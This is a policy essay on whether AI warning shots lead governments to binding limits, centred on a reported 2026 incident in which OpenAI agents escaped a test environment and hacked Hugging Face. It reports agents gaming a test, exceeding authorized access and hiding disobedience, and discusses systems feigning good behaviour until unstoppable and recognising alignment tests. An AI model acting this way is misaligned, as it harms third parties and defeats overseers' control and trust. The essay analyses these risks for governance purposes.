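A visible accident could plausibly make international agreement easier. Loss of control sounds like science fiction to many people, but it might stop sounding that way if a system shut down part of a power grid and resisted attempts to stop it. Even a severe accident may not convince sceptics, however. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a post from 2024, cites a study in which sceptics predicted that a series of AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would raise their estimate of the danger from 0.10 to 0.25 per cent.

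That is a large relative change. Someone who began at 10 per cent would end up at about 22 per cent if the same evidence multiplied their odds by 2.5. The sceptics would still be below 1 per cent, so the gap between the two would widen. But people made these forecasts in calm conditions, and they might change their minds more than they expected if they lived through such a disaster.

Critics also doubt that people would draw the right lesson from a disaster. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already understand what it would mean. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives the example of a terrorist who makes a biological weapon with AI. AI companies could respond that the world now needs them to build a better AI for defence. Anthropic made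 a similar argument after a smaller incident in 2025, when hackers used its model Claude to carry out most of a spying operation. The company said that the abilities the hackers had used also made Claude crucial for defending against such attacks. This argument is hard to counter because it has some merit. An accident would be stronger evidence for a limit if better AI defences would plainly not have prevented it.

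Another group of critics thinks governments can act without a disaster. *Warning shots*, an essay from August 2026, argues that Chernobyl is the wrong comparison, because politicians could wait for a reactor accident and survive it, but might not survive an AI accident. If they understood this, they would treat AI as seriously as a possible war. Attention to the risk might be enough to bring that about. If so, a less harmful event, such as the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, could have the same effect as a catastrophe. The essay gives the example of nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments recognized before anyone had exploded one, although the first governments to recognize it responded by trying to build the bomb.

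## How governments responded to the 2026 Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that runs a model-sharing platform. Nobody had instructed them to do either. According to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, an AI-written entry in an incident database, the agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test and stole no customer data.

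The breach is the most direct test so far of the idea that clearer evidence brings governments closer to agreement. It happened outside the laboratory, no human attacker was behind it, and governments have had more than four months to react. But it was a mild shock, because it killed nobody and the main victim was a company in the same country as the developer. A weak response to it is therefore little evidence of what governments would do after a catastrophe.

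### What the UN panel concluded

On 21 September, about two months after the breach, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on it. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said researchers had long named three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together in a real system that summer.

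The panel gave two explanations. The mundane one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are improving more slowly than the systems they contain. The more worrying one is that the way developers now train agents can give them goals of their own, which lead them to deliberately disobey safety instructions and hide what they have done. Both can be true, but they call for different remedies. A company can fix careless containment without a treaty, either on its own or because its government requires it. If the training methods are at fault, every developer that uses them has the problem, and the panel could not say whether today's safeguards would work against agents that can understand and plan around them.

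The panel neither predicted a severe loss of control nor treated its uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would stay controllable. This is a reasonable position for scientists, but governments could quote it to support either waiting or acting. The panel could also publish quickly because its findings do not need government approval, but no government had to accept them.

### The Security Council, a year apart

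The UN Security Council debated AI in September 2025, which allows a rough comparison of governments' positions before and after the breach. There, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). Britain's deputy prime minister was among the speakers who wanted formal controls on military uses. China's representative said the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*). The United States still rejected a global framework in June 2026, a few weeks before the breach, IANS reported.

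The UN Security Council met again on 23 September 2026. France, which held the presidency that month, called the meeting. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control.

France came closest to asking for restraint. Its foreign minister said AI's capabilities should develop no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks, and urged states to write common rules at the UN. The British foreign secretary wanted governments to ensure that systems were safe and companies were transparent, and to guard better against accidents. Shang and Tan (2026) reported both statements in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

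Kratsios again spoke for the United States, in a milder tone than in 2025 but with the same conclusion. He said that AI's rapidly growing capabilities were no reason to pause development or restrict it through new structures of global governance, according to *Советник Трампа выступил против глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet RT. He added that the United States was committed to diplomacy and dialogue, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

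China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation on AI risks, and for humans always to have the final say over military AI. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) also reports that he objected to exclusive technology blocs and to pressure on countries to take sides. He promoted the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body China had initiated in Shanghai. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) adds that Fu warned of "digital hegemony".

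China already supported global governance of AI before the breach, so Fu's speech is weak evidence that the breach changed China's position. Much of what he asked for would also give China more access to technology or more influence over the rules. In November he told the Council that countries should avoid "overstretching the concept of national security" and erecting technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). That sounds like a complaint about American chip controls. Xinhua's reports of the two speeches mention no offer to limit China's own most capable systems.

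Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, doubted that the Council should handle the subject. He argued that Western states had too many seats on the Council and would use it to entrench their lead in AI. He wanted other UN forums to address AI-assisted cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, and pointed out that experts in Geneva had just agreed on a report about the weapons. Repkin accepted that humans should control AI, but thought each state should decide how, according to RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026). He also insisted that any international dialogue work by consensus, which would let a single state block a limit.

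Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, did not ask for limits either. He said that AI had attacked his company but, "more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI". Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reports that the company used a Chinese model for its defence because comparable American tools restricted what it could do. Delangue wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do, and he warned against basing decisions on frightening stories. People can therefore use the same breach to argue for containing AI or for giving defenders more of it.

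The Security Council met for a briefing, which does not require a decision, and any of its five permanent members could have vetoed a resolution. Judging by their speeches, the United States and China held about the same positions at the UN as before the breach. They were more flexible in direct dealings with each other. Xi Jinping landed near Washington for a state visit on the day of the meeting, according to the Korean service of CRI (2026), part of China's state broadcaster.

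### What governments and companies agreed

| Step in 2026 | Who took part | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Attention |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September | The United States and China | Information sharing |
| White House Accord, 29 September | President Trump and American companies | Voluntary commitments |
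| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Nine countries and nine companies | Voluntary commitments, some information sharing |
| Talks in Shenzhen, November | Presidents Trump and Xi | Attention |
| Manchester Compact, proposed 30 November | Britain, so far | A proposal |

Nothing in the table is a binding limit on the systems anyone may build.

Finland and Norway organized *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The Call mentions AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real systems, which fairly describes the breach. The signatories wanted companies to accept mandatory testing by independent evaluators before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification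 and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The leaders of Canada, Germany, Singapore and South Africa supported the Call at its launch, but no leader of the Security Council's five permanent members did.

The US–China deal had fewer parties but matters more. In *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026), Axios reported that the United States had announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. If an AI system escaped in one country, that country's government could use the channel to warn the other and explain that it had not ordered an attack. Regular use could also help build common knowledge, since each government would see which incidents the other took seriously. Like the hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis, the channel does not restrict what either side builds.

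Six days after Kratsios addressed the Council, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The commitments were given deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know what the audits will cover.

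Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made similar promises to President Biden in July 2023, when they said they would have insiders and outsiders test their systems before release. The new accord improves on those promises by adding deadlines and auditors. It is also a larger concession than it would have been from Biden, because the current president has argued that the United States needs no new AI-specific regulation.

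The Paris Declaration goes into the most detail. Its text, published as the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), names loss of control among the risks to manage. Its main commitments are:

- Policymakers, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and publish the findings that are not sensitive in a standard format.
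- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- Developers will have ways to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use.
- Policymakers will offer whistleblowers confidential channels and protect them from retaliation.

The shutdown commitment is the clearest response to the breach, which happened during a company's own testing. Most AI rules apply when a company releases a model, so this commitment fills a gap. The signatories promised much less on sharing reports of serious incidents. They recognized the value of stronger arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration sets no capability limit, deadline or penalty.

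Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed, but the United States and China did not. Among the companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face signed, but Google, Meta and the Chinese developers did not. Only five of the twenty countries behind the Call also signed in Paris. Support may shrink as texts become more specific, though the low number may also depend on whom France invited.

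Earlier declarations had attracted broader support on weaker evidence. In November 2023, both the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognized that AI could cause catastrophic harm but called for little beyond research and more meetings. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. The Paris Declaration cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork but does not repeat that promise. The Paris text is more practical than either earlier agreement, but the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, are not part of it.

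Trump and Xi discussed AI again when they met in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump said afterwards, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and that the Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), did not find that agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

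Even if Bessent's account is accurate, China gave up little, because Fu had publicly asked for the same thing in September. An agreement from November 2024, before the breach, was much narrower but better documented. Both governments published statements that Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so each could hold the other to the published text.

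The newest initiative is the Manchester Compact, which British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to pursue it through its 2027 presidency of the G20, so unlike the Paris Declaration, the compact would start in a forum that includes the United States and China. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated AI law at home. Critics could fairly ask why Britain should wait for other countries before binding its own companies.

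The US government imposed binding rules in 2026, but without China's agreement. According to Fortune (2026), export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models for several weeks in the summer, starting before the breach. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The two countries were still competing over computing power after the breach, and the chip rule slows Chinese developers while leaving American ones free to continue.

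### How much of this the breach caused

Some of these steps might have happened without the breach. On 16 July, before news of it, a gathering of Nobel laureates, researchers and religious leaders called for responsible development and governance of AI (Arms Control Association, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). In late July, AI company employees published a letter asking for tools that could slow automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counts 1,134 signatures, which the organizers had probably started collecting before most people heard of the breach.

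AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly in September, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to figures cited by the Center on International Cooperation. ChatGPT did not exist at the time of the earlier count, so much of the increase must have come before July 2026. Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) attributes the alarm at the Assembly that week both to incidents in which people lost control of AI and to warnings from company insiders.

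The Hugging Face breach was also one of several incidents. Anthropic had disclosed that its model Claude gained unauthorized access to the infrastructure of three organizations. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June. Governments may have been reacting to the series of incidents, which would fit the gradual version of the argument better than the version that depends on a single shock.

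The breach's effect on governments is hard to separate from the effect of fast progress in AI, because weaker agents could not have carried out the breach. A government that worried about AI in September may have been responding to the breach, to the capabilities behind it, or to both. Kratsios, however, accepted that capabilities were rising fast and did not see this as a reason for restraint.

AI-assisted cyberattacks by people also rose, but their timing fits the government responses less well. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). That is too late to explain the Call or the US–China channel, but it may have influenced the Paris Declaration, which particularly emphasised misuse in cyberattacks as well as loss of control. Such attacks give governments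 a reason to share information about threats, but a weaker reason to limit frontier AI, particularly when defenders want to use it too.

OpenAI and Anthropic got much of what they requested. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists their executives' requests to the Security Council. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, quick reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing information about threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted common tests, ways to verify commitments, a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents, and narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. In Xinhua's account, neither executive asked for a cap on capability. The Paris Declaration, which both companies signed, later included standards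 and incident reporting.

The Call already included independent evaluation and incident reporting two days before Altman and Amodei spoke, so their public remarks cannot explain why those measures were in it. They may have lobbied for them in private, but it is at least as likely that governments and companies settled on the measures separately, because they are useful and cost the companies little. Most of what the companies' critics wanted did not appear. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), speaking for the Future of Life Institute, asked countries to license AI systems before development and release, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt work on AI that improves itself. The Paris signatories did recognize that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, but partly "to provide AI companies with legal certainty".

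Domestic politics helps explain why Washington chose voluntary promises. On 3 September the sponsors of state laws on frontier AI called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). The White House was therefore under pressure to respond, but Trump opposed new AI regulation and, in his speech to the General Assembly, opposed any international scheme to govern AI. An accord with companies let him respond without accepting either. If so, the breach helped prompt the administration to act, but its existing politics determined the form of its response.

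### Two ways to read the response

People who expect evidence to make agreement easier can point to this response. About two months after the breach, two rivals that had been arguing about chips for years announced a channel for AI incidents. The negotiators of the Chernobyl conventions took five months to agree on a duty to warn. Ozone diplomacy also began with a weak agreement, the Vienna Convention, two years before the Montreal Protocol. If a breach that physically harmed nobody led to this much, a worse one might lead to more, and by then governments would already have evaluators, auditors and contacts in the other capital.

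A sceptic can reply that everyone promised what was easiest for them. Companies agreed to audits against standards that did not yet exist, China repeated its existing position, and the United States offered dialogue while tightening its chip controls. The most specific agreement the leaders reportedly reached in Shenzhen was not in writing. The Vienna Convention is also an awkward precedent, because limits on CFCs cost little compared with limits on frontier AI.

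The response so far does not settle which view is right, because a slow start is likely under both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone sees a 50 per cent chance that evidence will eventually lead to binding limits. They might put the chance of seeing only talks, voluntary promises and an incident channel by December at 80 per cent if it will, and 95 per cent if it won't. Seeing that outcome should lower their estimate from 50 per cent to about 46 per cent (0.40 ÷ 0.875).

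The sceptic's account better explains what governments agreed to. In terms of the five steps, the breach added evidence, gave the UN panel something concrete to assess, and led some middle-sized countries to ask for more oversight. But the fourth step requires Washington and Beijing to see restraint as better than racing, and there is little sign of that yet. The American government said publicly that rapid progress was no reason to slow down. China said that humans must keep control, but a government can believe this and still race if it expects to keep control of its own systems.

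The incident channel will be a better test than more declarations, because a government may have to give something up to use it. An American company's agent intruded into an Australian government website in June, and Albanese did not disclose it until three months later, even though the two countries are allies. If an American laboratory's agent got into a Chinese network, Washington could warn Beijing only by admitting the failure and revealing something about the agent's capabilities. Beijing would face the same choice if a Chinese developer lost control of an agent. A prompt and detailed warning in either case would be good evidence that both governments had begun to treat loss of control as a shared danger.

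## Whether the evidence would come in time

Suppose a breach or an experiment did convince Washington and Beijing that they would probably lose control of a coming generation of AI. They would still have to negotiate limits, bring them into force and set up a way of checking them. Waiting for the evidence therefore works only if

date of convincing evidence + time to negotiate + time to put limits and checks in place < date of the danger.

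Here, "the date of the danger" means the last moment when limits would still help. That moment might pass unnoticed, for example if a company finished training a system that nobody could stop.

Nobody can forecast well when convincing evidence or the danger itself will arrive, but whether the evidence comes in time depends only on the interval between them. If the evidence comes three years before the danger, a treaty that takes two years will be in time whether the danger comes in 2030 or 2050.

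### How long treaties take

| Treaty | Negotiation | Agreed text to entry into force | Start of talks to first limits or inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START, on long-range nuclear weapons (2010) | 11 months | 10 months | Just under 2 years |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 9 months | 15 months | About 2½ years |
| US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles (1987) | 6 years | 6 months | Over 6½ years |
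| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 12 years | Over 4½ years | About 17 years |

New START is the most encouraging precedent for AI, since two rivals agreed on intrusive inspections in under a year. But negotiators could reuse many definitions and inspection methods from the 1991 treaty it replaced, and an AI treaty would have no such predecessor. The Chernobyl conventions took only five months, but they placed no limits on what countries could do.

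Governments can also stop first and negotiate afterwards. In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests without a treaty, a few months after they began seriously discussing a suspension. It lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing. But each side could detect most of the other's large tests from a distance, and nobody can yet detect an AI training run that way with much confidence.

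Checks on AI would also take time to set up. Scholefield and colleagues note that built-in devices that report a chip's location or use need more research, and that governments might have to replace or modify chips already in use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* avoids part of this delay by starting with human inspectors. It would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Governments would first have to find the chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

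This job gets harder with delay. The paper cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. Inspectors who wanted the same assurance would have to look for groups of about two chips instead of 16 after two years, and for single chips after three. By then governments might also have built secret facilities. If somebody had already trained a dangerous system, governments would have to control who ran it as well as who trained the next one. So the later the evidence comes, the longer the last part of the process is likely to take.

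### What the pace of AI does to the interval

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates AI agents by how long a human expert would need for the tasks they can do. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023.

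Suppose the first convincing signs of danger appear five doublings before the danger itself. Five is an invented number, and nobody knows the real one. The table shows whether a treaty that took about two years, as New START did, would be in time.

| Doubling time | Interval between evidence and danger | A two-year treaty would be |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2 years 8 months | 8 months early |
| 131 days | 1 year 9 months | 2 to 3 months late |
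| 65 days, twice as fast again | 11 months | 13 months late |

The same warning, from a system that falls short of the danger by the same amount, gives governments less time when progress is faster.

The doubling time looks fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift a forecast by about five months at 131 days per doubling. A more serious problem is that METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe capabilities relevant to AI R&D as "getting harder to measure" in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

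Some recent evidence points to the bottom row. METR assessed Anthropic and found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) reports these figures in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and says that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report.

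OpenAI's data seem even more dramatic. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

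*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, argues for a less alarming explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, in which case the new rate shouldn't last. Two broader measures of capability show no similar break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary. To explain the gap, METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had earlier found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures.

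Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the best case for slower progress. At an 80 per cent success rate, extrapolations from METR's chart gave task lengths 33 times those that OpenAI reported for real work inside the company, and 41 times those that Google reported. If only the level is wrong, a 33-fold error is about five doublings, which at 131 days each would put a forecast off by less than two years. But Naam finds that task lengths at OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the interval between evidence and danger could be much longer than the table suggests.

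In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than before, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still prevent runaway progress afterwards. One simple model in METR's *Notes*, from February 2026, forecast that AI research would be 99 per cent automated in about 2032.

2032 and Mowshowitz's "less than a year" show how much depends on the pace, though neither is a forecast of catastrophe. A treaty that took two years to agree would require convincing evidence by early 2030 if the danger began in early 2032, and would have required it by November 2025 if the danger began in November 2027. In the second case, a quick informal halt might still work, but a treaty with proper checks would probably be too late.

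### The evidence dilemma

Governments therefore face the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for evidence that may come too late. If they act early, they may ban something harmless or choose the wrong remedy. UN News' *AI explained* reports the UN scientific panel's warning that if they wait, the technology may already have moved on by the time they have enough reliable data to regulate. The panel thinks governments can still establish effective global rules, but perhaps not for long.

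Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a government which demands too much evidence before it regulates can make that evidence harder to collect. Companies hold much of the information and choose what to publish. After Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers also learn more about harms that are easy to measure, and many researchers depend on funding from the companies that regulation would affect. The published record is therefore likely to understate some risks, and a government that waits for better evidence may wait a long time.

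Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. This history is a reason to look at who is asking for more evidence, but it doesn't show that the request is wrong. Their stronger point is that rules can produce evidence. They list 15 regulatory goals that would help governments identify and study AI risks, and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do much more to meet them.

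Many people who want a high standard of proof for costly rules support measures that would produce evidence sooner. Governments could collect reports of accidents, protect outside researchers from lawsuits when they test models in good faith, and make companies test models before release and disclose the results. These measures cost far less than a limit on frontier AI, so justifying them takes less evidence. The evidence they produce might still come too late, and Chinese officials might distrust what American companies had disclosed to an American agency.

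### When it pays to wait

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that it can be worth postponing an irreversible choice, even one that looks profitable today, if more information is coming.

Suppose a government could dam a valley. The dam is worth 10 if the valley is ordinary, but would cause a net loss of 8 if the valley holds something irreplaceable, and the two are equally likely. Building now is worth 1 on average. If the government first spends a year on a survey, it builds only if the valley is ordinary, but the delay reduces the dam's value from 10 to 8, so waiting is worth 4 on average. The difference of 3 is the option value, the value of keeping the choice open.

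Opponents of early limits on AI can likewise argue that governments should find out whether they need a treaty before agreeing to one, because it creates inspectors, officials and habits that may be hard to get rid of. But companies go on building while their governments wait. If a system might escape permanently, training it could be irreversible, like flooding the valley, and holding back keeps the choice open.

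Suppose there is an even chance that the danger is real, a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, and decisive evidence will arrive in a year. Limits would do 2 units of harm during that year. If the danger is real, there is a chance *r* that the catastrophe happens before the evidence arrives. Limits imposed now prevent 50*r* units of harm on average, so they are worth having if *r* is above 4 per cent.

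Now suppose governments could never lift the limits, and permanent limits would cost another 30 if the danger turned out not to be real. On average that adds 15 to the cost of acting now, so *r* has to exceed 34 per cent. Anything that makes limits easier to lift therefore strengthens the case for imposing them early.

This reasoning assumes that the evidence will arrive whatever governments do. If researchers can learn about the dangers of powerful systems only by building them, a halt would delay the evidence too. Amodei raised this objection to a pause in 2023. It is stronger against a complete halt than against a limit. Researchers could continue to study existing systems, and Finke expects AI to keep improving under a cap on computing power, through better data and methods.

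### If the danger shows itself too late

If clear evidence of the danger comes only after the danger itself, a treaty based on that evidence will be too late. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* predicts that the hardest problems of control will appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. A system with its own aims would gain little by trying to escape while people could still stop it, so it might behave well until they no longer could.

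Tests might not reveal that a model is dangerous. In METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor report having AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. If a new model does better than the last one on tests of alignment, it may be safer, or it may be better at recognising the tests. The evidence from tests could therefore become less informative as the danger grows.

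There are good reasons to doubt that the danger would stay so well hidden. A system would have to judge correctly when it was strong enough to succeed, and developers run many different models in huge numbers of copies. If each of 50 systems independently had a 5 per cent chance of making a visible attempt too early, the chance of at least one would be about 92 per cent. The chance would be lower if the systems had similar training and tended to make the same choice. Still, the break-in at Hugging Face was roughly what a usable warning would look like, because the agents were capable enough to leave their test environment but weak enough for the company to fight off.

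It is less certain that such a warning would persuade people. They could blame the breach on careless security, and a developer can train away the behaviour that people noticed without knowing whether it has removed the cause. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after nine successful flights, as an example of how a good record can mislead. But engineers had found damaged seals after earlier shuttle flights and had advised against launching in cold weather. Managers, who had seen the shuttle return safely each time, went ahead.

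Weaker AI systems will therefore probably give some warning, but each government can explain it away, especially if accepting it means giving up a lead. Governments may find it easier to agree on what would count as a warning before they know whose system will produce one.

### Agreeing now to act on later findings

Before the evidence arrives, governments can draft the text of an agreement, build the checks and decide how to respond, which leaves less to do afterwards. How well this works depends on who decides that the evidence has arrived, and on whether a government that dislikes that decision can block it.

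| What governments prepare | Who judges the evidence | How a party could block the finding |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger clause | The body or measurement that the clause names | Withhold records, dispute the cause or use a veto |
| A treaty drafted in advance | Each government, when it decides whether to sign | Decline to sign |
| A framework convention | The parties, at their regular meetings | Refuse consensus, or refuse to ratify what others agree |
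| A conditional AI safety treaty | Public AI safety institutes | Deny access, put pressure on its institute or not enforce a pause |
| Finke's time-limited treaty | A new organization proposes conditions and the parties decide | Reject the conditions |

A trigger clause is a commitment that states make now and takes effect when a specified finding or event occurs. Chatham House recommends that governments agree on red lines in advance, and that each adopt emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions. Under court supervision, a government could then quickly demand data from companies or temporarily restrict their operations.

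Suppose the United States and China agreed to a 90-day halt if experts confirmed that a system had escaped control. If both countries' experts had to confirm it, either government could block the halt by telling its experts to withhold confirmation. Letting either country's experts start the halt alone would prevent this, but a government could then raise a false alarm to slow its rival.

Even honest experts would face a trade-off between missing real escapes and causing false halts. Suppose each team recognises a real escape 70 per cent of the time and wrongly reports one 10 per cent of the time, independently of the other. Requiring both teams to report an escape before a halt would catch 49 per cent of real escapes and cause a false halt in 1 per cent of other cases. Letting either team trigger a halt would raise those figures to 91 and 19 per cent. False alarms do less harm when halts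 are short, so it is easier to let one side start a short halt alone.

A trigger based on a measurement would leave less room for argument. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to compare their models by pretraining loss, as a step towards "a shared scientific basis for future pacing efforts" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). But OpenAI measures loss on its own private code. Rivals would need a common test set that no developer could train on, and a way to check that each reported its best model. Even then, loss measures how well a model predicts text, not whether people can control it.

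The treaty banning all nuclear tests shows how a poorly chosen trigger can fail. It opened for signature in 1996, but takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Several, including the United States and China, never have, so it is still not in force after 30 years. More encouragingly, governments built most of its monitoring network anyway, and the network has detected every nuclear test that North Korea has announced. Governments could likewise build checks for AI before they agree on the limits.

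A treaty drafted in advance requires the least commitment. Chatham House thinks such a draft should settle the main obligations and how to enforce them, but consist of parts that governments can adapt to the crisis that occurs. Its example is the amendment to the Montreal Protocol that phases down hydrofluorocarbons, gases that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. An American-led draft was ready years before the parties adopted the amendment in Kigali in 2016, but having it did not make the governments agree any sooner. Chatham House accepts that the use of any draft would still depend on political will.

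Framework conventions go a step further by setting out general duties in a first treaty and leaving the details to later ones, called protocols. Scholefield and colleagues describe advice from José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas that a convention on AI should list its likely protocols at the start, with timetables for negotiating them. Without a timetable, the protocols can take a very long time. Governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992, but the first protocol with binding cuts came into force only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it. The climate parties also decide by consensus, so a few governments can hold up a decision. The ozone treaty lets a large enough majority tighten existing limits, which would be better protection against this if rival powers accepted such a rule.

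Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty under which developers above a set level of computing power would have to let AI safety institutes, which are mostly government bodies, test their models during training. If the institutes were not convinced that a model's risk was acceptable, states would have to make sure that its development stopped. Developers would therefore have a reason to supply evidence, since a lack of it could halt their work.

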